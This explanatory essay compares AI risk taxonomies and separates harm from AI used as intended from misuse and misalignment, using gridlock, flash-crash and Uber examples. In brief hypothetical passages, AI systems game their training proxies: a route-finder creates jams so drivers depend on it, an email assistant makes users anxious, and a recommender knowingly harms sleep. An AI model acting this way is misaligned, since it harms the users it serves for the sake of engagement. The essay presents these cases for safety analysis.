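# Catastrophic harm from AI systems used as intended, and how it differs from misuse and misalignment

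## What does it mean for AI used as intended to cause a catastrophe?

Harm from intended use is harm that results when people use an AI system for its ordinary purpose, without meaning harm, and the system is not knowingly acting against its developer's intentions. Most writing on the dangers of AI covers other risks, mostly misuse by criminals or hostile states and misalignment, in which a system has goals its developers never wanted. According to *TASRA* (2023), an early attempt at a fuller list of society-scale risks, most research papers on such risks had looked at the misalignment of a single advanced system.

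A technology can do great damage without misuse or misalignment. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) illustrates this with the European railways of 1914. The timetables interlocked, so a government that wanted to mobilise its army had to do it fast and all at once. On one prominent reading, this helped to turn a crisis into a world war that grew largely out of defensive decisions. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but any harm they did came from running as their engineers had planned.

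Catastrophic harm from AI used as intended has no agreed name, and published taxonomies list it under several headings. The standard example is the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and rebounded within an hour during mostly ordinary automated trading.

### Three questions

A harm counts as harm from intended use when the person was using the AI system for its ordinary purpose, nobody meant harm, and the system did not knowingly act against its developer's intentions.

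Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to cause harm, or for a purpose they know is harmful. For example, a hacker might have a model plan an attack on a water company's computers. Misalignment means that an AI system takes harmful actions that it knows its developer did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a system whose confident answers pass human checks even though it knows they are wrong. A malfunction means that a system fails to do what its makers built it to do, as when a driverless car's cameras miss a parked lorry.

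Shah and colleagues use "knows" very broadly, to cover anything present in the system or its training that could in principle predict the harm, even if the system could never put it into words. A loan-scoring model with a learned bias against a minority therefore counts as misaligned, even though it has no plan to do harm. By contrast, suppose a chatbot makes a joke about death to a user who, unknown to it, is at a funeral. They call that a mistake, because the system doesn't know its output will cause harm. A mistake need not be a malfunction, since the chatbot may be working properly with the information it has. This broad definition of "knows" limits harm from intended use to cases where the cause lies at least partly outside the system, in facts it lacks or in what other people and systems are doing.

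The question about ordinary purpose rules out more cases. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems, classes harm as unintentional when users unknowingly misuse a system or take it outside its intended scope. An example would be a clinic that lets a general-purpose chatbot set drug doses. The staff mean no harm, but they aren't using the chatbot for its ordinary purpose, so the case is neither misuse nor intended use as defined here.

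A "catastrophe" is harm large enough to damage a whole society or humanity, such as a power failure that lasts for months across a continent. An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity could not recover. Authors use different thresholds. Shah and colleagues consider only "severe harm", meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold for what it calls systemic risk. Its definition, which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) adopts, covers foreseeable damage to public health, safety or "the society as a whole" that can spread at scale. An event could meet that definition without endangering civilisation.

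### One jam, four causes

Suppose most drivers in a large city take directions from AI route-finding assistants, and one evening the ambulances cannot get through. This story has four versions, all with the same result.

In one version of the traffic jam, an attacker has broken into the service and sends cars to the streets around the hospitals. In another, the developer trained the system to get drivers to open the app more often. The system has learned that jams make drivers depend on it, so it creates them, even though it contains the information that its developer would object. In a third, the system misreads the map, treats a closed bridge as open, and sends half the evening traffic towards it. In the last version, nothing is wrong with any assistant. Each finds its driver a side street that saves four minutes, but doesn't account for the small delay that one more car imposes on everyone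 behind it. When a hundred thousand assistants do this at once, the side streets fill and traffic stops.

| Why the ambulances are stuck | Did anyone mean harm? | Did the system knowingly act against its developer's intentions? | Were people using it for its ordinary purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker directs the traffic (misuse) | Yes | No | No |
| The system creates jams to keep drivers dependent (misalignment) | No | Yes | Yes |
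| The system misreads the map (malfunction) | No | No | Yes |
| Good advice to each driver adds up to gridlock (intended use) | No | No | Yes |

The malfunction and the gridlock get the same answers, so a malfunction during ordinary use falls inside the category as defined. Excluding it would be hard, because engineers could reasonably disagree about whether a route finder that ignores all the other route finders is broken or only limited. Correcting the map would end the malfunction, but in the gridlock no single assistant has an error to correct. This makes the gridlock the harder case and the reason the category is worth having.

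The gridlock involves no bad users, so refusing to serve them does not prevent it. Training models to behave well is not enough either. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) points out that individually well-aligned systems can still take part in harmful collective dynamics.

Milder forms of the gridlock have already happened. *Algorithmic navigation reduces route diversity and amplifies emissions inequality in cities* describes how, in 2017, navigation apps kept sending drivers off congested highways and through the narrow streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, until residents could not get out of their driveways. In October 2024, travellers in an Italian mountain area followed Google Maps around a motorway queue and got stuck in the villages. Neither case involves ambulances, and the harm from delaying one is hard to estimate. *Emergency Department Closures and Patient Outcomes*, a review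 of research on emergency room closures, includes a study in which at least ten extra minutes of driving raised deaths among heart-attack patients, but other studies in the review found no consistent link.

One experiment also comes close to the invented city. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 AI agents repeatedly chose between two identical roads. (An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps with little human direction.) All the agents ran on the same small OpenAI model. Travel time on a road was 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers using it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. When a daily message named the road that had been emptier the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. The researchers then added a one-sentence warning that many drivers would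 see the same tip and switch. With the warning, about 96 per cent of the agents used the same road, the average trip took 95 minutes, and the pattern held for 100 rounds. The agents mostly explained their choices by saying that other drivers would crowd the emptier road.

The parallel is imperfect because the agents made plausible but poor choices, whereas every driver in the invented city gets sound advice. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any agent in the crowd could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching. Two other companies' models also tended to avoid the emptier road after the warning, but this added only 3 to 5 minutes, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the model.

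### What "unforeseen" can mean

People often call harm of this kind unforeseen, and the word covers very different situations.

Sometimes nobody could have foreseen the harm. Shah and colleagues imagine someone asking an AI system to design a new chemical compound, which turns out to have destructive properties that the system did not know about. They concede that their principle for catching misalignment, an overseer who knows everything the system knows, would miss this. The overseer would find nothing wrong inside the system, because the harm comes from a fact about the compound that the system does not know. If no human expert knew it either, the harm was completely unforeseeable.

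Probably more often, somebody could have foreseen the harm but did not. In the gridlocked city, for example, a traffic engineer could have simulated what happens when every driver takes the same kind of advice, but the developer never asked one. Foreseeing the harm would have been harder than it seems in hindsight, since a warning that looks obvious afterwards may have been one of several hundred beforehand.

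Sometimes people do foresee the risk of harm and accept it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018, which commentators at first blamed on the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the whole unit.

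Someone at Uber chose to run a higher risk of a death, though nobody there wanted one. The same would be true of a navigation company that saw ambulances blocked in its own simulation and launched anyway. Such cases are harder to classify because the lack of intent to harm, though real, is a weaker excuse. The definition still includes them as long as the harm is a side effect that nobody wants. How far a company can go on after seeing the evidence before its conduct amounts to misuse is disputed.

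### Why scale matters

Nearly every widely used technology has side effects that nobody wanted. Most stay small because somebody notices them and acts. Driverless taxis are a current example. *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, 2026) describes new state rules requiring licences and emergency response plans, introduced after robotaxis blocked first responders. A few weeks later, the US road-safety regulator identified a "pattern" of such interference across driverless vehicles and demanded a solution from their makers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). This kind of harm is easier to address because a stationary car in front of a fire engine is easy to see and to trace to a company.

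The question about catastrophe is therefore which side effects could grow large before anyone corrects them. One worrying kind of harm appears only after most people have adopted the technology. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024), Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues looked for this in simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome. They fed real route recommendations from services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom into a traffic simulator and raised the share of drivers who followed them from zero to 100 per cent in steps of ten. At full adoption, traffic used up to 14 per cent fewer road segments than with no navigation service. In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell when few drivers followed the advice, but for most services this benefit had disappeared somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent adoption.

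In Rome, Bing Maps cut emissions most when 20 per cent of drivers used it. Beyond a certain level of adoption, its users raised emissions to as much as 9 per cent above the level with no navigation service. A city that ran a trial with a fifth of its drivers would have recorded a success and expanded the service. A routing option that accounted for fuel consumption followed much the same curve as the others. In Milan, however, several services kept cutting emissions up to full adoption, by about a fifth.

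The two-road experiment has a similar threshold. Ezaki and colleagues also ran groups of 20 in which people and AI agents shared the roads and everyone got the tip with the warning. The average trip took 61 minutes with 5 agents, 62 with 10, 71 with 15, and about 96 in groups made up entirely of agents. People had drifted towards the road that the agents avoided, which kept the traffic balanced as long as there were enough people, so testing the agents as a minority would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

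A traffic jam like Leonia's clears within hours. To become a catastrophe, a side effect would have to escape correction, either by moving faster than people can react or by building up so slowly that no single day calls for action. Shah and colleagues are fairly relaxed about sudden harm from mistakes. They argue that ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and that it should work about as well on AI. They make exceptions for military systems, where competition may push a country to deploy AI despite extreme stakes, and for research that produces a dangerous technology before anyone understands it. They also observe that there is in principle plenty of time to counteract slow harms that no person or system intends. Leonia's residents had time too, but they could see the jam outside their front doors, and a slower harm may have no such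 visible sign.

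## Where do risk taxonomies place harm from intended use?

In early 2019, most people who wrote about the dangers of AI sorted them into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe misuse as the unethical use of AI, most clearly for malicious ends such as faking a video to disrupt politics. They describe accidents as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. People discussed reviewing AI research before publication to keep dangerous tools from those who would misuse them. To prevent accidents, researchers tried to build systems that engineers could understand and that would not fail badly in unfamiliar conditions.

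Harm from intended use has no obvious place in this scheme. "Accident" is the closer label for the gridlocked city, since nobody wanted the jam, but understanding each route finder better and testing it in every kind of weather would not have prevented the jam.

### The last step in the chain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both groups focus on the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines for users and engineers, limits on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for whoever was to blame. The chain is often much longer, which gives governments more places to intervene.

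Their railway example shows what this approach can miss. The last step towards war in 1914 was governments deciding to mobilise. An investigator would have found no misuse of the railways and no accident, since the trains ran to plan. The investigator would have found the interlocking timetables only by looking at earlier causes.

To identify such cases, Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask how much the risk would have fallen if one agent had behaved differently, for example if a terrorist had lost access to a weapon or an engineer had been more careful. If it would have fallen greatly, it makes sense to focus on the individual. If it would have stayed about the same, the cause lies in structure, their term for the incentives and surroundings that shape everybody's choices. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.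 The risk in 1914 was structural if the railways were to blame, because a more patient minister in one capital would still have faced neighbours who had to mobilise fast.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a worry among nuclear analysts that AI could help one state find another's missiles and submarines. If the second state doubted that it could strike back after an attack, it would have a reason to strike first in a crisis, even if its motives were purely defensive. The resulting war might be fought entirely with weapons that contain no AI, so there would be no AI incident to classify as misuse or accident. They say it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is.

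The test depends on who counts as one agent. Changing one driver's assistant would not relieve the city's gridlock, but if a single company supplied all the assistants, it could spread drivers over several routes and perhaps prevent the jam by itself. In Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, for example, the 50 agents that crowded onto one road all ran on the same model. The same jam can therefore look like a structural problem if many companies supply the software, or a design fault if one company does.

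Zwetsloot and Dafoe avoided some of this difficulty by offering structure as a perspective to use alongside the other two. An event can have both a culprit and a structural cause. Later taxonomies often made structure a separate category, and that required deciding which events belong in it.

### What the makers expected

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell built the classification in *TASRA* around accountability. They borrowed the form of a fault tree, a diagram in which safety engineers start from a failure and keep dividing its possible causes until every cause has a place. Their starting point is that an AI technology has harmed a whole society. Five questions follow:

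1. Is there a unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, that is primarily accountable for the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did that group expect the technology to have a major impact on society? If not, the harm is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
3. Did the group expect a substantial risk to society? If not, the harm is Type 3, "worse than expected".
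4. Did the group intend to harm anyone? If not, the harm is Type 4, willful indifference.
5. Was the group acting mainly for a state? If not, the harm is Type 5, criminal weaponisation. If so, it is Type 6, state weaponisation.

Type 1 covers technology with many makers, none of whom is uniquely accountable. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, employers use a free algorithm to predict whether a job applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders struggle to find work, and more of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm, which directs them towards unemployed people and is then trained on the arrests. The algorithm has identifiable inventors, but the harm comes from employers and police forces who each use it for their own reasons. In another Type 1 story, a network of automated companies gradually stops serving people.

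Their example of Type 2 is a chatbot that helps people talk through stress. In a six-month trial, users report large benefits and almost never regret using it. The makers release a free version, and more than half of people aged 20 to 30 become regular users. The bot often advises them to get some distance from the source of their stress. A person who gets this advice alone usually gives it only a passing thought, but when several friends get it, they take it more seriously, and many leave their jobs or universities together. The trial missed this effect because it did not recruit whole groups of friends. Unemployment rises and public education suffers.

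Critch and Russell conclude that a system should adjust its behaviour to how many copies of it are running, a requirement they call scope sensitivity. For example, a bot can harmlessly persuade one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park, but a million copies making the same suggestion would badly overcrowd it. To avoid this, the copies would have to communicate at least a little, so that each knew roughly how many others there were. The route finders in the gridlocked city lack this information.

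The example for Type 3 is a hypothetical email assistant with over a billion users. It drafts replies and privately explains to the user why each draft is a good idea. When a user can't arrive at a party until nine, for instance, the assistant advises against telling the host about an earlier appointment, because she might be jealous or offended. The assistant learns from how often users send its drafts, and they send more drafts when the assistant makes them nervous. Over several years, a large part of the population becomes more anxious and more easily offended. The company expected the assistant to have a large effect on society, but not a bad one.

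Type 4 differs in what the company expects. In the example, an automated testing system discovers that a firm gains customers when its users create problems for one another that only the firm's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the firm never finds a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. One of them arranges an outside audit, but it is inconclusive because the system is too opaque to analyse. Nobody set out to hurt the users, so the case can still barely count as harm from intended use.

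Most harm from intended use would fall somewhere in Types 1 to 4, but so would much misuse, because the questions are about the makers, not the users. In another Type 2 story, a social media company generates artificial hate speech to train a filter, the collection leaks, and people who want to incite hatred start using it. Because the company didn't intend harm, the tree puts the leak in the same category as the chatbot that gave out well-meant advice.

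The tree has a place for every societal harm, but Critch and Russell point out that this alone doesn't make it useful. Sorting harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every harm. They defend accountability as a better basis because it suggests where to look for new risks and which policies might work. Considering accountability also exposes a weakness in an earlier taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which assumed that a system's creators share one intention. There may be no such intention when many systems with different purposes interact.

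### Sorting by remedy

Other taxonomies group risks that similar measures would reduce. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) names four sources of catastrophe and labels each by its kind of cause. Malicious use is intentional. An AI race has an environmental or structural cause, because competition pushes companies or countries to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them, although this is in nobody's interest. Organisational risks are accidental and arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the institutions that build them. Rogue AIs are systems that people cannot control for reasons internal to the system.

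In Hendrycks and colleagues' taxonomy, harm from intended use could fall under the AI race or organisational risks. They illustrate the race with military leaders who accept a 10 per cent chance of human extinction because the alternative is a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. Such choices may be rational for each leader but disastrous together. Under organisational risks, they cite the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in complex systems because nobody can foresee every interaction between the parts. The remedies for the race are regulation and international agreements, while those for organisational risks are audits and a better safety culture.

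The gridlocked city still fits neither heading well. Drivers do compete for road space, but no company has to release a route finder it believes is unsafe, and no organisation has had an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues may not mind this, since they set out to identify the main sources of catastrophe rather than classify every harm.

Shah and colleagues also sort risks by remedy, and give more exact tests for their four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Harm is misuse if the user asked for or intended it, misalignment if the system knew its output would cause it, and a mistake if the system did not know. In all three cases, the system must have produced the output, or series of outputs, over a short enough period that one can treat the surrounding society as constant. Otherwise the harm is a structural risk.

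One of their examples is an AI agent that runs a power grid. It has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes a power cut. Another is a medical system that reads only digital records, in hospitals where staff pass on important facts by word of mouth. In both cases people are using the system for its ordinary purpose.

The paper defines structural risks in two ways. In the summary, they are harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. This is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. In the main text, Shah and colleagues define them as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes extend over a long time. Their examples include AI companions that draw people away from human relationships, and a gradual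 transfer of political and economic responsibility to machines. Both definitions cover slow harms with many participants, but a fast harm with many participants can meet the first definition without meeting the second.

These tests separate two of Critch and Russell's stories that looked alike. The email assistant makes people anxious because its flawed training rewarded it for doing so, which is probably misalignment on Shah and colleagues' very broad understanding of what a system "knows". The stress chatbot gives advice that is reasonable for one person, but harm results from how groups of friends react. This is a mistake or a structural risk, depending on how long the harm takes.

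Shah and colleagues argue that a developer can in principle assess misalignment by examining the model alone, but that assessing the other three areas requires looking at how and where people use it. Better training could fix the email assistant, but someone who examined only the stress chatbot might not find a fault to correct.

### What happened to the entry on shared dependence

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to an official list of AI risks. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. It has three headings. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and weapons development, while malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society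 and the economy. (This is not the AI Act's sense of the phrase.)

That definition of systemic risk suits harm from intended use, since it requires neither a malicious actor nor a malfunction. But the chapter has only two sections under that heading, on labour markets and human autonomy, while the previous edition had six. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique from the field of system safety, lists the earlier six as labour markets, the global divide in AI research, market concentration and single points of failure, the environment, privacy, and copyright.

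The lost entry on market concentration and single points of failure was the most relevant to sudden harm from ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that finance, healthcare and other critical sectors could become vulnerable if they all relied on a few general-purpose models and one of them had a problem. It also found little research on how to predict or mitigate such failures. An earlier version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), gave the example of several banks that rely on the same model and inadvertently make similar choices.

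A flaw in the shared model is a malfunction that affects every user at once. But the banks could get into trouble even if the model worked perfectly and gave each of them sensible advice, because they would still make similar choices. A more reliable model would remove the flaw but not that similarity. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* draws a related distinction between reliability and safety.

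It is not entirely clear why the entry on market concentration disappeared. Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the second edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They name bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of what the first edition also addressed, but don't mention market concentration. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw still lists concentration of power among the wider impacts that the report reviews, though that is not quite the same concern as many banks relying on the same adviser.

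Financial authorities in the United Kingdom have kept working on the risk of relying on a few suppliers of AI models and infrastructure. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee identified this reliance as a way AI could threaten the whole financial system, and that a consortium the Bank of England set up in 2025 made it a main line of work. The paper also notes that it is hard for banks to manage the risk themselves, because no single firm can fully observe how far its rivals depend on the same supplier.

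### Counting the entries

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathered 1,725 entries from 74 existing frameworks. Where the description was clear enough, it coded each entry by the entity that causes the risk (a human, an AI system, or other), by intent, and by whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35 per cent of entries, and the remaining 30 per cent were unclear or mixed.

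Their supplement gives the combinations:

| Risks that arise after deployment | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|
| A human is the cause | 18% | 4% |
| An AI system is the cause | 5% | 14% |
| Other, including interaction between the two | 2% | 2% |

Unintentional harm caused by humans after deployment seems closest to harm from intended use, and it makes up only 4 per cent of the entries. But Slattery and colleagues coded each entry as its source presented it. If a well-meaning bank relies on a model and the result is bad, the harm may be attributed to the bank in one framework and to the model in another, so the 4 per cent does not measure the whole category. The three unintentional figures add up to about a fifth of all entries, but that total also includes systems that fail and biased systems that Shah and colleagues would call misaligned.

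Slattery and colleagues' coding of intent creates another problem. They count a risk as intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and as unintentional if it is unexpected. A company that foresees a harmful side effect and carries on is therefore a source of intentional risk, even if it would strongly prefer to avoid the harm. This coding would group Critch and Russell's Type 4 with terrorism.

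The repository also sorts risks by subject into 24 subdomains, and the average framework covers 8 of them. One subdomain, multi-agent risk, includes failures that cascade from one AI system to another. Only 7 per cent of the frameworks (about 5 of the 74) mention it. Slattery and colleagues suggest that future lists pay it more attention because AI systems increasingly act on their own and interact with each other.

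These percentages show what taxonomy writers have thought to include, not how dangerous each risk is. A risk that appears in fifty lists may be less likely or less severe than one that appears in five. A single reviewer coded each entry, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would code them the same way. Still, the low figure for multi-agent risk is hard to explain by coding alone, and it is consistent with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint that people look for a culprit or a faulty machine.

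### The flash crash in each scheme

The 2010 flash crash is a good test case because it really happened and it happened fast. Only *TASRA* explicitly assigns it to a category. The other placements below follow from each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Where the flash crash goes | What this way of sorting is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse or accident | Accident, loosely, since most of the programs did what their makers built them to do | Finding a culprit or a fault |
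| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Structural, unless one trader's conduct made the difference | Finding earlier points at which to intervene |
| *TASRA* | Type 1, diffusion of responsibility | Finding who is accountable, and noticing when nobody is |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not classified, but used in the chapter on AI races to show how a "flash war" might start | Matching each source of catastrophe with remedies |
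| Shah and colleagues | Structural by the number of participants, but too fast for the timescale test | Showing a developer what it can prevent by working on its own model |
| Bengio and colleagues | Systemic, if the programs had been general-purpose AI, though neither section covers it | Giving governments a short list of new risks with the evidence for each |
| Slattery and colleagues | Unintentional and after deployment, caused by AI or "other", in the multi-agent subdomain | Showing what other lists leave out |

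The crash is hardest to classify in Shah and colleagues' taxonomy. Programs from many firms took part, which suggests a structural risk, but in their main text they reserve that label for causes that leave plenty of time to act, and the crash was over within the hour. Its speed would fit a "mistake", but they define a mistake as a short series of outputs from an AI system that directly causes harm, and no trading program caused the crash alone.

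Applying the timescale test to the cause of a harm, instead of to the harm itself, would make the flash crash a structural risk, because automated trading spread over many years and regulators could have prepared for a crash at any point during them. But it would also make almost any sudden failure of a technology that spread slowly a structural risk, including the power cut that Shah and colleagues call a mistake, so the test would no longer separate structural risks from mistakes. Shah and colleagues warn that their areas overlap and leave gaps, so the crash does not refute their scheme, but it falls in a gap that matters for harm from intended use.

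Other cases also fall into different categories depending on the taxonomy. For Bengio and colleagues, the overloaded power line is a malfunction and the gridlocked city is a systemic risk. For Shah and colleagues, the power line is a mistake and the gridlock, if it lasts long enough, is a structural risk. In *TASRA*, either case could be Type 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on who made the software and what they expected. Each placement is reasonable for its purpose, since a regulator assigning responsibility needs different categories from an engineer deciding what to fix.

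Because harm from intended use is scattered across categories, it can be in every taxonomy and still get little attention. Shah and colleagues place nearly all of it under mistakes and structural risks. They set aside mistakes because they think severe harm from them is unlikely, and structural risks because an AI developer can do little about them without new norms or institutions.

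## Where are the borders with misuse and misalignment?

Whether a harm counts as harm from intended use depends on what people meant to do and what information the system had, and both come in degrees. A company can overlook a danger it should have noticed, or notice it and decide that the profit is worth the damage to other people. A system can have information about a harm without doing anything like deciding to cause it.

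### Between innocent use and malice

Lawyers have long distinguished between levels of knowledge in people who cause harm. The discussion under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post by Whittlestone and a co-author, lists five such levels. The examples here apply them to a navigation company like the ones in the gridlocked city.

| Grade | Meaning | What the navigation company does |
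|---|---|---|
| Intent | The harm is the aim | Sends cars to the hospitals to block the ambulances |
| Oblique intent | The harm is a known side effect | Sees in its simulation that ambulances will get stuck, and launches anyway |
| Recklessness | There is a known chance of the side effect | Sees the jam in one simulation out of ten, and launches anyway |
| Negligence | The company should have known of the chance | Never runs a simulation, though any traffic engineer would have advised one |
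| Accident | Nobody could have expected the company to know | Runs every reasonable test, and the jam arises in a way no expert had considered |

Only the first row is plainly misuse. In the other four, the company wants drivers to save time and the late ambulances are a side effect, so all four fit the definition of harm from intended use.

Oblique intent is the hardest to place because lawyers treat it as a form of intent. But the company that ignores its simulation still differs in practice from the attacker, who would try again if the jam never happened. The company would be pleased to avoid the jam, and would probably accept a cheap way to keep ambulance routes clear.

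Under these grades, a company that runs a simulation and launches despite a bad result is more culpable than one that never ran it, so a company that expects a bad result has a reason not to run the simulation. The idea of negligence partly corrects this, since it holds people responsible for what they should have known. It is also hard to establish what a large firm knew, because the engineer who saw the simulation and the manager who approved the launch may never have spoken.

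### Is a known side effect an accident?

AI researchers argued about these cases in early 2023, after David Krueger objected to sorting existential risks from AI into accidents and misuse in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly or negligently, without accounting for externalities (harms to other people). He considers this the default for any technology with large externalities unless governments regulate it.

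Krueger argues that calling the result an accident absolves people who should have known better. "A known side-effect is not an accident," he wrote in the comments. He also objects to calling it misuse, because that suggests they set out to do harm, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He argues that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit.

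Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind paper on risk areas, disagreed about the word "accident". He pointed out that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that sounded like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger thought this was a good point, but he worried that people who blame the developer will conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less cautious.

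Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, noted that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault. Steven Byrnes replied that President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear plant failure, had "accident" in its name and still assigned plenty of blame. Coutu would have preferred "incident" there. Evan Murphy proposed replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Rob Bensinger doubted that this would help, because AI researchers who don't feel reckless at work might conclude that a warning about "recklessness risk" was meant for someone else.

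Shah and Byrnes seem to be right about the meaning of "accident", since people do blame companies for accidents. But Krueger later clarified that he mainly objected to treating "accident" and "misuse" as a dichotomy, and the Boeing example doesn't answer that objection. If every harm must be one or the other, a harm that someone foresaw and accepted fits neither category well.

In place of "accident", Byrnes suggested referring to incidents not specifically intended or desired by the people who ran the code of an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broadly human-level abilities). Krueger answered that even this very broad definition assumes there is such a thing as "the AGI code", which rules out many possible risks. The gridlocked city illustrates his point, since no single program caused the jam.

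Byrnes came to agree that the dichotomy between accident and misuse is a poor one for existential risk, and gave an example that fits neither category. Two countries each order an AGI to win a war, and together the systems kill everyone. Byrnes would not call this an accident, because each system did what its generals wanted, and he would not necessarily call either country a bad actor. Krueger thought it odd to say that the designers intended this outcome. He suggested treating intentions as incomplete specifications. In this example, the generals asked for victory without specifying much of what they wanted to survive the war.

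The war is also a hard case for harm from intended use. The generals meant to harm the enemy, so a strict reading of the definition excludes the war. But nobody intended the harm that made it a catastrophe, and punishing or removing one side's generals might not have prevented that harm.

### Why the Uber car did not brake

The fatal Uber crash of 2018 is a smaller case of an accepted risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use it to show how the explanation people choose affects the remedy they look for.

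The self-driving car had detected the victim in time, but its engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared it was too sensitive. Commentators at first blamed the "incredibly brittle" vision systems of such cars, which would call for better sensors and software. The explanation may still be technical, because the engineers would have had less reason to disable a brake that reacted only to real dangers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that more engineers, or more capable ones, might have helped.

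An organisational explanation starts with the decision to switch off the brake and the pressure to impress a new chief executive. Possible remedies include a safety officer who can keep a car off the road and does not depend on the unit's success, or the audits and stronger safety culture that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

The structural explanation extends to the rest of the industry, because Uber's unit had poor market prospects and had to keep up with rivals. A safety officer at Uber could have kept the brake enabled, but the company might then have fallen behind a rival that took the same risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore look to legislatures, agencies and courts, which can impose rules and liability on every firm at once. They say the biggest practical obstacle is usually regulators' lack of resources and competence.

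No regulator can order rival countries to keep a safeguard in place. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". A general in that position faces similar pressure to the Uber engineer.

These explanations are compatible, and which one matters most depends on the question. A single, more cautious engineer could probably have prevented this death, but would have done much less to reduce the risk of similar deaths across an industry under the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test of changing one agent's behaviour can therefore give different results for a single event and for events of that kind in general.

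Even people who accept the structural explanation disagree about how much it excuses. Whittlestone and the co-author wrote that the crash could also be "well-described" as an accident, because the engineers showed some incompetence. A commenter doubted that the engineers were unaware they were making the car less safe, and thought they had put looking good ahead of safety. Perhaps, the commenter suggested, they had told themselves that it would make little difference or that their jobs left them no choice. On the legal scale, this would be recklessness. One of the two co-authors agreed that the crash was not simply an accident and softened the wording to "can partly be described as an accident".

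### When a system learns the wrong goal

Developers often cannot measure what they want from a system, so they train it on a measurable stand-in, or proxy. A video company that wants satisfied viewers, for example, may train its system on minutes watched. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a related problem: a model may improve rapidly at tasks where success is easy to measure, such as coding, but remain unreliable at those that need social judgement.

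Suppose the video company trains its recommendation system to maximise viewing time. The system learns to show alarming videos late at night because they keep some people watching, and those people sleep badly as a result. The system has done what its training rewarded. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, whether this is misalignment depends on what the system knew and what the developer intended.

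In one version, the system receives only clicks and viewing times, and nothing in its data or training relates to sleep, so it does not know about the harm even in the broadest sense. This is a mistake or, if the damage builds up slowly across society, a structural risk. Either way, the harm comes from intended use.

In another version, the system also reads viewers' comments, many of which complain of exhaustion. It can predict which viewers will suffer, but it recommends the same videos anyway. If the developer would object, this is misalignment, even though the system has no secret plan. Shah and colleagues explicitly count harm that a system makes no attempt to hide as misalignment. They also include a system whose training has led it to "honestly believe" that its developer is wrong and that some harmful action is good.

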